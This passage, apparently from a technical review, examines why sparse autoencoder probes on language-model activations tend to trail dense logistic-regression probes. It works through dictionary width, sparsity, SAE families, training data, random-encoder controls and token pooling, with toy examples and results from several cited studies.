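Researchers who want to try other layers may be unable to, because training an SAE takes a lot of compute and most people rely on public ones. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs at a single depth in each model. A dense probe can use any layer of any model whose activations are accessible. This flexibility is an advantage for practitioners, so a test that takes it into account is fair to them. But it doesn't affect how well an SAE represents the concepts at the layer it was trained on.

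### Width made little difference

A wider dictionary has room for narrower concepts. An SAE with 16,000 latents might have one latent for baseball, while an SAE with a million might have separate latents for players, scores and stadiums. Researchers call this feature splitting. A probe for baseball might then need several latents from the wide SAE but only one from the narrow SAE, while a probe for stadiums would work better on the wide one. So there is no obvious reason why one width should work best across a varied collection of tasks.

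Kantamneni and colleagues compared the average test AUCs of the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 and found that narrower SAEs did slightly better, though the trend was almost flat. They kept three widths (16,000, 131,000 and one million) instead of picking the best one, because they wanted to make as few decisions as possible from test data.

A wider dictionary contains more latents that separate the training examples by luck, but this effect grows slowly with width. If no latent had anything to do with the task, and the differences between the two classes' averages were independent and normally distributed, the largest difference among 16,000 latents would on average be about 4.1 standard errors from zero. Among a million latents, it would be about 5.0. Making the dictionary sixty times as wide therefore increases the largest chance difference by only about a fifth. In practice, many latents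 are inactive throughout a given dataset, which makes both differences smaller.

A flat average could still hide differences between tasks. A wide SAE might help with stadiums and hurt with baseball, for example, and the two effects would cancel out. The quiver test allows for this by using validation data to select the width separately for each dataset. Width is therefore unlikely to explain the SAE probes' poor results in that test, at least when there is enough validation data to choose well.

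### Less sparse SAEs made better probes

L0, the average number of latents active per token, mattered more. At a given width, SAEs with higher L0 gave better probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues list the weaker performance of low-L0 SAEs among their main findings.

The toy SAE from the first section shows one reason. Latent B, which records the drinking place, has an activation of 0.8 on "closes", the last token of "The bar closes". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 would make the SAE sparser and set B to zero on that token. B would still be active on "bar", but the probes in the main experiments use only the last token. An SAE probe would therefore lose the 0.8, which a dense probe would still get.

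A strong sparsity penalty can also change what the latents represent. Suppose pubs and closing times often occur together. A single latent in the direction (1.5, 0.8) could then rebuild the activation on "closes" exactly, which would otherwise take both A and B. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 1, the loss on that token would be 1 for the combined latent, 2 for A and B together, and 1.64 for A alone. If the combination is common enough, training will favour the combined latent, and a probe for drinking places would then have to work with a latent that also measures whether something is closing. Commenting on experiments with toy SAEs, Till similarly expected that SAEs might learn common combinations at the expense of rarely active features.

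A sparser code is easier to read. At an L0 of 114, the reader has an average of 114 latents to look up for each token, compared with 193 at an L0 of 193. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, the average latent is active on one token in about 1,150 when L0 is 114, and on one in about 680 when it is 193. A latent that is active on fewer tokens tends to be easier to describe, because the texts that activate it have more in common. But a code can be too sparse, as the combined latent for pubs and closing shows, because a short code can still blur two concepts.

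An SAE without any sparsity could in principle keep all the information in the activation, and a probe on all its latents would in effect be a dense probe. The trend with L0 therefore partly means that SAE probes improve as SAEs lose some of the sparsity that distinguishes their latents from ordinary activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main Gemma experiments on the SAE with the largest L0 at each of three widths. Because the largest L0 did best, an even less sparse SAE might have done better, which would narrow the gap to the dense probe. That improvement would matter less to anyone who wanted a probe made of a few readable parts.

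The Llama experiments favoured SAEs less, since they used one SAE with 128,000 latents and an L0 of only 55. On an average token, a probe with 128 latents would have at most 55 nonzero inputs. If the Gemma trend carries over, a less sparse SAE would have done better on Llama too. But the two models' SAEs are of different types, so their L0 values may not be directly comparable.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) can show such trends across hundreds of public SAEs, through an interface that plots different measures against each other. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE types using some of the SAEs trained for this benchmark, all with 16,000 latents and from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Scores at any single L0 were somewhat noisy, so they averaged over datasets and took the best L0 for each type. This is a sensible way to compare SAEs with each other, but measuring how much of the gap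 to a dense probe a better L0 would close also requires the dense probe's score on the same tasks, and ideally a choice of L0 that doesn't depend on the test scores.

### Choosing an SAE because someone has described it

Kantamneni and colleagues did not use the same SAEs throughout, and the reasons for their choices differed:

| Experiment | Model and layer | Width | L0 | Reason for the choice of L0 |
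|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, scarce data, class imbalance | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,000, 131,000 and one million | Largest at each width | Best probing results |
| Label noise | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,000 | Largest at that width | Best probing results |
| Covariate shift | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 131,000 | 114 | Descriptions of the latents existed |
| Replication | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 128,000 | 55 | The SAE came from Llama Scope |

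The covariate-shift test used an SAE whose latents have descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the latents of public SAEs. The paper's plots of how scores change with $k$ used a less sparse SAE of the same width, with an L0 of 193. The annotated SAE has about 41% fewer active latents per token.

Nobody has reported how much the choice of a sparser code affected the result. The advantage of a higher L0 was measured on ordinary test sets, and it could be larger or smaller when the texts change. There is some reason to expect it to be larger. In the reconstruction test by Smith and colleagues, the information that an SAE lost hardly mattered for familiar prompts but mattered much more for unfamiliar ones. If a sparser code loses more of that information, choosing it could lower scores most when the texts change.

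The living-room dataset shows why one can't be sure whether a different sparsity would help the SAE probe. On French translations of the sentences, none of the probe's eight latents had an AUC above 0.65. An SAE with an L0 of 193 might have had a latent that was active on living rooms in both languages, or it might only have had more latents tied to English.

The descriptions were a limited advantage because they did not always show which latents would do well. Of the eight latents, the one that did best in French had a description about laboratory equipment, and the language model that ranked the eight by relevance had put it last. Its score may come from an accidental cue in the French sentences, or the description may be wrong. Other descriptions were clearly incomplete. For example, the latent that detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had a description about names of researchers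 and scientific authors.

Language models also wrote new descriptions for the latents studied in the paper. This would presumably have been possible for a less sparse SAE too, though with less help from Neuronpedia's existing tools. The main comparison under covariate shift needed no descriptions, since an AUC depends only on the latents' activations and the labels.

The test is realistic for someone who wants a probe with readable parts, since they might well pick the annotated SAE. It gives weaker support to the broader claim that SAE probes generalise worse than logistic regression, because it used only one dictionary, and not the kind that had given the best probing results. Running the SAE with an L0 of 193 on the same eight test sets would show how much of the shortfall came from the choice of dictionary.

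## Does the result depend on the kind of sparse autoencoder and its training data?

Two SAEs with the same width and L0 can still differ in the rule that decides which latents are active and in the text that produced their training activations. The best-known results in which SAEs lose to baselines involve public SAEs from 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs, which are JumpReLU SAEs, and repeated their tests with a TopK SAE from Llama Scope. If a newer kind of SAE or better training data produced much better probes, those results would be out of date.

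### How an SAE picks its active latents

Every family of SAE multiplies the activation by the encoder matrix to get one raw score per latent, but the families differ in which scores they keep. The table applies four rules for keeping scores to the toy SAE from the first section, where latent A stood for things that shut and latent B for drinking places.

| Family | Which latents are active | Setting in this example | Code for "bar" | Code for "closes" |
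|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All with a positive raw score | 0.2 subtracted from every score | A 0.1, B 1.8 | A 1.3, B 0.6 |
| TopK | The K highest scores on each token | K = 1 | B 2.0 | A 1.5 |
| BatchTopK | The highest scores across a whole batch of tokens | Four latents for the three tokens | B 2.0 | A 1.5, B 0.8 |
| JumpReLU | All whose score exceeds a learned threshold | Threshold 0.5 | B 2.0 | A 1.5, B 0.8 |

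(The capital K is a property of the SAE, while k is the number of latents that a probe may use.)

The activation on "closes" is (1.5, 0.8), and the raw scores are 1.5, 0.8, −1.5 and −0.8. The TopK SAE keeps only A, so it rebuilds the activation as (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.64, and the code loses the drinking-place meaning. The JumpReLU SAE keeps both A and B and rebuilds the activation exactly. A TopK SAE that kept two latents would also rebuild "closes" exactly, and it would keep the 0.3 on "bar" that the JumpReLU threshold removes. So TopK tends to lose information on tokens where many latents have high scores, while JumpReLU loses weak signals wherever they occur. Either loss could hurt a probe, depending on the concept.

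BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a training batch, so a complicated token can have more of them than a simple one. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold, because otherwise a token's code would depend on which other texts were in the batch.

ReLU SAEs have a quirk of their own. Their usual penalty is the sum of the latents' activations instead of the number of active latents. For a single latent with raw score $s$, the loss

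$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, every active latent comes out 0.2 too low. This makes the reconstruction worse, but a probe can mostly live with it, because subtracting the same amount from all the active values of a latent leaves their order unchanged.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a wide SAE has several narrow latents in place of a general one. A related effect, absorption, is harder to notice. It can arise whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

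Suppose the mammal direction is (1, 0), the pig direction is (0, 1), and the activation on "pig" is (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct this activation with a mammal latent and a pig latent. It could also give the pig latent the direction (1, 1) and leave the mammal latent inactive. Both solutions have zero error, but the second needs only one active latent, so its sparsity penalty is lower. The mammal latent then fires on mammals except pigs, and a reader couldn't tell this from its typical examples.

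To see what this does to a small probe, suppose that a latent is active on a share $c$ of the positive texts and on none of the negative ones. If ties count as half, a probe on that latent alone has

$$\text{AUC} = c + \frac{1 - c}{2} = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that is active on 95% of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. Its AUC would be 0.975. If splitting instead divided a concept equally among ten latents, the best single one would have an AUC of 0.55, and a probe would need all ten to reach 1. So splitting can greatly lower the AUC of a probe that uses few latents, while mild absorption lowers it only slightly on average.

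Absorption becomes more serious when the test texts differ from the training texts. If all the positive test texts were about pigs, the mammal latent's AUC would be 0.5. A dense probe trained on other mammals could still recognise pigs, because the activation on "pig" contains the mammal direction. An SAE probe would need the pig latent, which it can learn to use only from training examples that mention pigs.

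Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in December 2024, attack both problems by changing the loss. They order the latents and require the early ones to manage without the later ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $M$ is a list of dictionary sizes, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000. The SAEBench version uses the BatchTopK rule to enforce sparsity.

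In the pig example, suppose the first dictionary contains only the mammal latent and the second contains both. If the mammal latent is inactive on "pig", the first dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2, compared with 1 if the latent is active. This reduction of 1 in the loss outweighs the penalty for one more active latent as long as that penalty is below 1. For the same reason, the small dictionary keeps a general baseball latent, since it has too few latents to represent players, scores and stadiums separately.

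### Eight families on the 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether two years of new designs had improved SAE probes. Using the 16,000-latent SAEBench SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared eight families at their best L0: the original ReLU design from October 2023, an updated ReLU version, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka. (Gated SAEs decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. In p-annealing, the penalty changes during training, so that it gradually comes closer to counting active latents.)

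With 16 latents per probe and standard conditions, the newer families of sparse autoencoder did slightly better. The trend wasn't statistically significant, and the scores varied by much more than the apparent improvement. Under harder conditions, such as scarce data and unbalanced classes, there was again at most a possible slight improvement.

This is good evidence against a large jump in quality, but weaker evidence that the family makes no difference. With only eight points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Six of the eight designs also appeared between late April and the end of July 2024, so the trend depends heavily on the oldest and newest designs. Release date is also a crude measure of progress, since most of these designs were meant to improve the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error, while Matryoshka SAEs were meant to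 reduce feature splitting and absorption.

The width of the autoencoders may also have hidden some differences between families. Karvonen and colleagues found the families easier to tell apart with 65,000 latents than with 16,000.

Training several SAEs per family from different random seeds would allow a more sensitive test. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for SAEs trained from five random seeds on rescaled activations from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For one configuration, the average AUC over the 113 tasks was 0.791 with one latent and 0.859 with five, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.004 and 0.002. If other families are equally stable, five seeds per family would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.005 in average AUC between two families' one-latent probes.

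### What SAEBench adds

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs from seven families, with three widths and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures, including probing. Their probing test has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. They focus on probes with a single latent to measure how well individual latents match concepts.

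The one-latent scores fell within a narrow range. Matryoshka SAEs did best in the usual L0 range, but the best scores overall came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. ReLU was the worst family at reconstruction and had the most absorption, so a less sparse SAE can evidently make a better probe even when its family does worse on most other measures.

The family mattered far more for disentanglement, that is, for whether different concepts have different latents. One of these tests starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which therefore learns gender along with profession. The researchers then switch off a small number of latents related to gender, typically 20, and measure how much better the classifier becomes at recognising professions in a balanced set:

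$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy, and the ideal probe is one trained directly on profession. If switching off the latents raised the accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74, and the ideal probe's accuracy were 0.95, the score would be 0.4.

On this test and on absorption, Matryoshka SAEs beat the other families by 30 to 40%. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most families got worse at separating concepts, probably because of splitting, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. However, their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

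The formula for $c$ helps explain why such a clear advantage hardly shows up in probing. If absorption hides a concept on 5% of the positive texts, eliminating absorption raises the AUC by only 0.025. But the same 5% could matter a lot to someone who switches off a latent to remove the concept.

No SAE family closes the gap to a dense probe in these results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, reports accuracy on the SAEBench tasks for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probes on five latents reached 0.849 with a BatchTopK SAE and 0.843 with a JumpReLU SAE. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.94 by probing the whole activation of another model, Pythia-1B. The comparison across models is rough, and five latents are far fewer inputs than a dense probe gets, but the two families differ by less than one percentage point, and the gap to the dense probe is about nine.

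Supervised methods also do better on disentanglement. In the RAVEL test, researchers edit the model's activations to change one fact in its output without changing related ones. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. A method trained specifically for such edits scored 0.87 in SAEBench. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored about 0.72 on the same model and layer.

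Success on the SAEBench tasks also doesn't guarantee a large gain on a broader collection of datasets, since *Shaped SAEs* reported only a marginal gain on the 113 datasets.

### Would more training data help, or different data?

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training uses them for whatever reduces the average error most. Patterns that are rare in the training text contribute little to that average, so they may never get a latent.

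In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Some features were present in one example in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0, so each feature could have had its own latent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. All four kinds explained 71% of the variance in the activations, so reconstruction error did not reflect the difference in recovery.

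TopK's advantage on artificial features may not carry over to language models, because those features occurred independently of each other and real concepts don't. In another artificial experiment, discussed by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when K rose from 20 to 50. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found no special advantage for TopK.

More training data hardly changed one-latent probing accuracy in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), although it would be the obvious remedy if rare concepts were the problem. The experiments covered four families of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, trained with between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Some SAEs trained on less data did better than the 500-million-token version. More data didn't steadily reduce absorption either. Choosing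 a more varied set of activations, instead of a random one, made no consistent difference to probing.

The amount of data did change which latents the SAE learned. After 5 million training tokens, only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B closely matched a latent in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million. So two SAEs can have almost entirely different latents and still get similar probing scores. The similar scores make it unlikely that the published SAEs did worse than the baselines because their training was too short, though 500 million tokens may be too few for very rare concepts.

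Changing the training data helped more. The Gemma Scope SAEs for Google's chat model were trained on that model's activations on ordinary web text formatted to look like user prompts. This data included none of the model's own replies in a conversation. When these SAEs did poorly at detecting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs lacked latents for concepts specific to chats. They trained new SAEs from scratch on conversations, and separately fine-tuned the existing ones on conversations.

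Training new SAEs from scratch worked about as well as fine-tuning the existing ones, which means training them further on conversations. The team recommend fine-tuning, which is quicker. Whether they fine-tuned SAEs for the chat model or for the original model made little difference.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked mainly by making harmful intent easier to find in the SAE's code. The best single latent became significantly better at detecting it, and in some cases came close to the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts. But the SAE still lost much of the same information. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction scored 0.039 below one on the raw activation, compared with 0.048 before fine-tuning.

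Testing an SAE on text very different from its training data makes SAEs in general look worse than they need to. But Smith and colleagues' main probing results come from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs and fine-tuned versions of them, so they don't show whether a Matryoshka SAE trained on conversations would close more of the gap. The team names Matryoshka SAEs as a recent reason for optimism.

Some other changes to SAE training have had little effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares standard SAEs with a variant called the "bypass" SAE, using five training runs of each. The variant's average probing accuracy over four tasks was 0.26 percentage points higher on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and the confidence intervals for both differences included zero.

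### How much of the score comes from training the SAE?

If SAEs with very different latents can make equally good probes, it is natural to ask whether the latents need to be learned at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with its partly random SAEs, which come in three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns normally.
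- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- With a frozen encoder, random numbers largely determine when each latent is active, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.

The paper's main result is that these SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring, for example, 0.69 against 0.72 in one-latent probing. This overstates how little training matters for probes. An SAE probe uses the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, and the SAE that scored 0.69 had a trained encoder; only its decoder was frozen.

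The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. One of its directions can be 0.8 times its random starting value plus 0.6 times the direction of some concept, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The frozen encoder is the cleanest control for probing. With an L0 of 160, the accuracies are:

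| Model and layer | Family | One latent: trained | One latent: random encoder | Five latents: trained | Five latents: random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.638 | 0.849 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.635 | 0.843 | 0.747 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.722 | 0.900 | 0.812 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.701 | 0.900 | 0.795 |
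| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.874 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.682 | 0.882 | 0.766 |

Training the encoder adds 5 to 12 percentage points to the probe's score with one latent and 8 to 12 with five. Guessing scores 0.5, so a probe on a random encoder has about two thirds of the trained encoder's advantage over guessing with one latent, and almost three quarters with five.

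A random encoder can do this well because the researchers use labelled examples to pick the latents that best separate the two classes. Each Gemma SAE has 73,728 latents, and with that many random directions, a few will point slightly towards the concept by luck. SAEBench has a similar baseline that doesn't use an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues picked the best single number in the activation on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and it gave an accuracy of 0.65, about the same as the random encoder.

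The fair measure of what an SAE's training achieved is how much it outscores a random encoder with the same width and L0. For an SAE that scores 0.72 in such a test, that difference is about 0.08, out of the 0.22 above guessing. The total also includes the effects of information that was already easy to find in the activations and of using labels to choose the latents, so reporting it alone overstates what training achieved. Learned latents do better than random ones, but the dense probe still does better than both.

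Another kind of control randomises the language model but not the SAE. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the overall interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models in several settings. A latent with a convincing description may therefore reflect patterns in the text that appear in the activations even when the model has learned nothing.

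Probing is better at telling SAEs for a trained model from SAEs for a random one. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B before the model was trained, when its weights were random, and after. The SAEs for the trained model did significantly better in one-latent probing. Those for the random model did about as well as, or worse than, single numbers taken directly from the activation.

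Dense probes need the same control. A dense probe was 84% accurate on the random version of Pythia-1B and 94% accurate on the trained version. Many of the tasks must be solvable from the words alone, since a random network can pass on information about its input but hasn't learned what any of it means. When a dense probe beats an SAE on such a task, the SAE may have lost some detail about the wording rather than a concept the model had learned.

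### Newer SAEs

Most of the evidence still comes from Gemma 2 models. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. No published study seems to have compared its SAEs with dense probes on a broad set of tasks. Ghosh and colleagues include a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but they compare SAEs with each other.

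Researchers could repeat the quiver test on Gemma 3 without training new SAEs. Adding Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 or more latents would cover the SAE family and widths for which existing tests are least conclusive. Comparing each SAE with a random-encoder version would then show how much of any improvement came from what the SAE had learned.

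## How does pooling over tokens change the result?

A text of 1,000 tokens gives a classifier 1,000 activations, or 1,000 SAE codes, but the text has only one label. Pooling combines the tokens into one input or one score. Comparisons have often used different pooling for the SAE and the baseline, and some of the better results for SAEs come from those comparisons.

Kantamneni and colleagues avoid pooling in their main experiments by using only the last token. This is common in probing studies, since only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. But that activation may not contain the relevant information from earlier tokens. A probe can also classify texts by which token comes last instead of by the property being studied. In one of their datasets, for example, texts by ChatGPT more often end in a full stop and texts by people more often end in a space.

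### Six ways to get one score from many tokens

The toy text "The bar closes" has the activations (−0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 2.0) and (1.5, 0.8). Suppose a probe for drinking places uses the direction (0, 1), which is also the direction of latent B.

| Method | What the researcher does | Result for "The bar closes" |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Uses only the activation on "closes" | (1.5, 0.8), which scores 0.8 |
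| Mean-pooling | Averages the activations | (0.3, 1.0), which scores 1.0 |
| Max-pooling of raw coordinates | Takes the highest value of each number in the activation | (1.5, 2.0), which scores 2.0 |
| Max-pooling of latents | Takes the highest activation of each latent | A 1.5, B 2.0, C 0.9, D 0 |
| Pooling of per-token scores | Scores each token, then takes the highest score or the average | Scores of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.8, so the highest is 2.0 and the average 1.0 |
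| Attention-pooling | Takes a weighted average of the scores, with weights that depend on the activations | 1.86 |

Averaging the activations and then scoring them with a linear probe gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. The order can change the result if pooling takes the maximum instead of the average.

An attention-pooled probe learns two directions. One of them, $v$, scores each token as an ordinary probe would, and the other, $q$, determines how much each token counts:

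$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The table uses $v$ = (0, 1) and $q$ = (0, 2). The dot products with $q$ are 0.4, 4.0 and 1.6, which give the three tokens weights of about 2%, 89% and 8%, so the probe relies mostly on "bar". If $q$ were zero, all tokens would count equally and the result would be mean-pooling. If $q$ were a very long vector in the same direction as $v$, almost all the weight would go to the highest-scoring token, and the result would be close to the maximum.

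This flexibility helps because the best rule depends on how a concept appears in a text. Suppose each text has 100 tokens, and each token's score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one task, the concept raises a single token's score by 4. In another, it raises every token's score by 0.3.

| Where the concept shows up | AUC with the average score | AUC with the highest score |
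|---|---|---|
| One token, by 4 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Every token, by 0.3 | 0.98 | about 0.7 |

Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal when it is concentrated in one token, while taking the maximum discards most of the evidence when every token contributes a little. An attention-pooled probe can learn either behaviour from the training data. Its formula doesn't include token positions, so it can select the last token only if activations at the end of a text differ from the others. This is a reason to keep a last-token probe as an alternative.

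### Why max-pooling works for latents and not for coordinates

A latent's maximum over the tokens measures how strongly it responded anywhere in the text, and a maximum of zero means it was never active. The individual numbers in a raw activation don't usually have this kind of meaning.

Suppose a concept lies along the direction (1, 1), and a text has two tokens with activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Each token scores 3 − 3 = 0, so neither shows any sign of the concept. But the highest value of each coordinate is 3, so the pooled vector is (3, 3) and scores 6, which strongly but wrongly suggests to a classifier that the concept is in the text. A latent with the direction (1, 1) would have a raw score of zero on both tokens, so its maximum would also be zero.

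Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens can also hide real evidence of a concept. If the concept lies along (1, −1), a token with the activation (2, −2) scores 4. Adding a token with the activation (0, 5) changes the pooled activation to (2, 5), which scores −3.

The axes are arbitrary, but the pooled result depends on them. If we describe the tokens (3, −3) and (−3, 3) with axes along (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, taking the highest value on each axis gives a vector with nothing along (1, 1), so the false evidence disappears even though the tokens are the same. Kantamneni and colleagues make this objection when they say that activations are unlikely to have privileged dimensions. In the toy text, pooling the coordinates left the drinking-place score unharmed only because latent B happens to point along an axis.

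For a dense probe, a closer counterpart to max-pooling latents is to score each token and take the highest score, but the two methods are still not equivalent. A probe on several max-pooled latents can combine evidence from different places in the text, such as a dangerous pathogen in one sentence and a way to spray it in another. The highest per-token score comes from a single token, so it can reflect both pieces of evidence only if that token's activation contains information about both.

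Max-pooling latents has its own drawback, because it makes the code much less sparse. In the SAE with an L0 of 114, the average latent is active on one token in 1,150. If tokens were independent, such a latent would be active at least once in about 1% of ten-token texts and 58% of 1,000-token texts. Long texts therefore give a probe many more active latents, including irrelevant ones.

### The Anthropic study

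In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect prompts related to bioweapons. They reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that SAE probes could slightly beat probes on raw activations, but they presented the work as preliminary.

The probes were logistic regressions trained on synthetic prompts, using the middle layer of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs' training data included extra biology text. In the main comparison, the SAE probes used latents max-pooled over tokens, and the baseline used raw coordinates max-pooled the same way.

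On the smaller model, the pooled SAE probes did about as well as the baseline on synthetic test prompts, or slightly better. On Sonnet, the SAE probes did best on the synthetic prompts, while raw activations were slightly ahead on a test set labelled "human". According to the paper, max-pooling put the SAE probes ahead on every synthetic set.

Max-pooling suits SAE latents but can scramble raw activations, so applying it to both may not be fair. An SAE probe that slightly beats this baseline might not beat a raw-activation probe with a more suitable form of pooling. Max-pooling seems to have helped the raw-activation probes on the synthetic prompts too, but the baseline was probably still weaker than it needed to be.

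On the "human" set, last-token probes did better than max-pooled ones for the smaller model. Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that max-pooling may overfit to the synthetic prompts, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They also noted that both pooling methods lose information, and that attention-based pooling might help both the sparse autoencoders and the baselines.

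The Anthropic researchers found a larger advantage for SAEs when they translated synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, which writes data as letters and digits. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. Some of that gap could also come from the baseline's pooling, but it is harder to dismiss than the small differences on ordinary prompts. The result also contrasts with Kantamneni and colleagues' living-room example, in which the best English latent failed on French. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the Anthropic SAEs came from different models and had extra training on the relevant subject.

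### What happened when the baseline got better pooling

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether multi-token SAE probes keep their advantage against a stronger baseline. They trained SAE probes on 128 max-pooled latents and, as the baseline, attention-pooled probes on the raw activations. For the final comparison they used the quiver test, in which validation data determined whether each side used pooling on a given dataset.

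| SAE side | Baseline side | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled latents | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled latents | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

Pooling over tokens for SAEs but not for the baseline makes SAEs look about nine times as successful. More than half of the resulting wins disappear when the baseline can also use several tokens.

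The percentages are based on few datasets. The paper reports a sample of 60 random datasets but lists scores for 46. The three rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and no whole number of wins out of 60 gives 2.2%. The second and third comparisons therefore differ by five wins.

The scores are more informative than the wins. The following AUCs are averages over the 46 datasets, with a dash where the paper lists no scores.

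| Input to the probe | Last token | Mean-pooled | Max-pooled | Attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.934 | – | – | 0.940 |
| SAE with an L0 of 408 | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.924 | – |
| SAE with an L0 of 68 | 0.908 | 0.881 | 0.922 | – |

Pooling over tokens for both the baseline and the less sparse SAE barely changes the average gap between them. The baseline leads by 0.015 with last-token probes and by 0.016 when it uses attention-pooling and the SAE uses max-pooling.

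Pooling also narrows the gap between sparser and denser SAEs. With the last token, the SAE with an L0 of 68 is 0.011 behind the one with an L0 of 408, but with max-pooling it is only 0.002 behind. The toy SAE may explain this. When a higher threshold removes the drinking place from the code for "closes", a maximum over the tokens still picks it up from "bar". Some of the weakness of low-L0 SAEs in the main experiments may therefore come from using only the last token.

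One can still object that the baseline used learned pooling while the SAE probes used a fixed rule. A researcher could put latents into the attention formula in place of raw activations, as Bricken and colleagues had suggested for both sides. With 128 latents, $q$ and $v$ would have only 256 learned parameters in total. It is hard to guess how much this would help, but the mean-pooled SAE probes did badly, so the pooling method clearly matters for latents, and max-pooling may not be the best choice.

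More tokens don't automatically help the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues compressed each token's activation to 20 numbers, concatenated them across tokens, and trained logistic regression on the result. This did worse than using the last token alone on nearly every dataset.

### A positive result with several changes at once

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for SAEs. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 of about 100 on three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages.

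Their preferred method adds up each latent's activations over all tokens, then turns the sum into a yes or a no:

$$F_i = \sum_t z_{t,i}, \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_i > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For "The bar closes", the sums are 1.5 for A, 2.8 for B, 0.9 for C and 0 for D, so the binarised code is (1, 1, 0, 0). Logistic regression then uses the binarised values of the whole dictionary. The main baseline was a probe on the last token's activation, and the comparison also included a classifier based on word counts.

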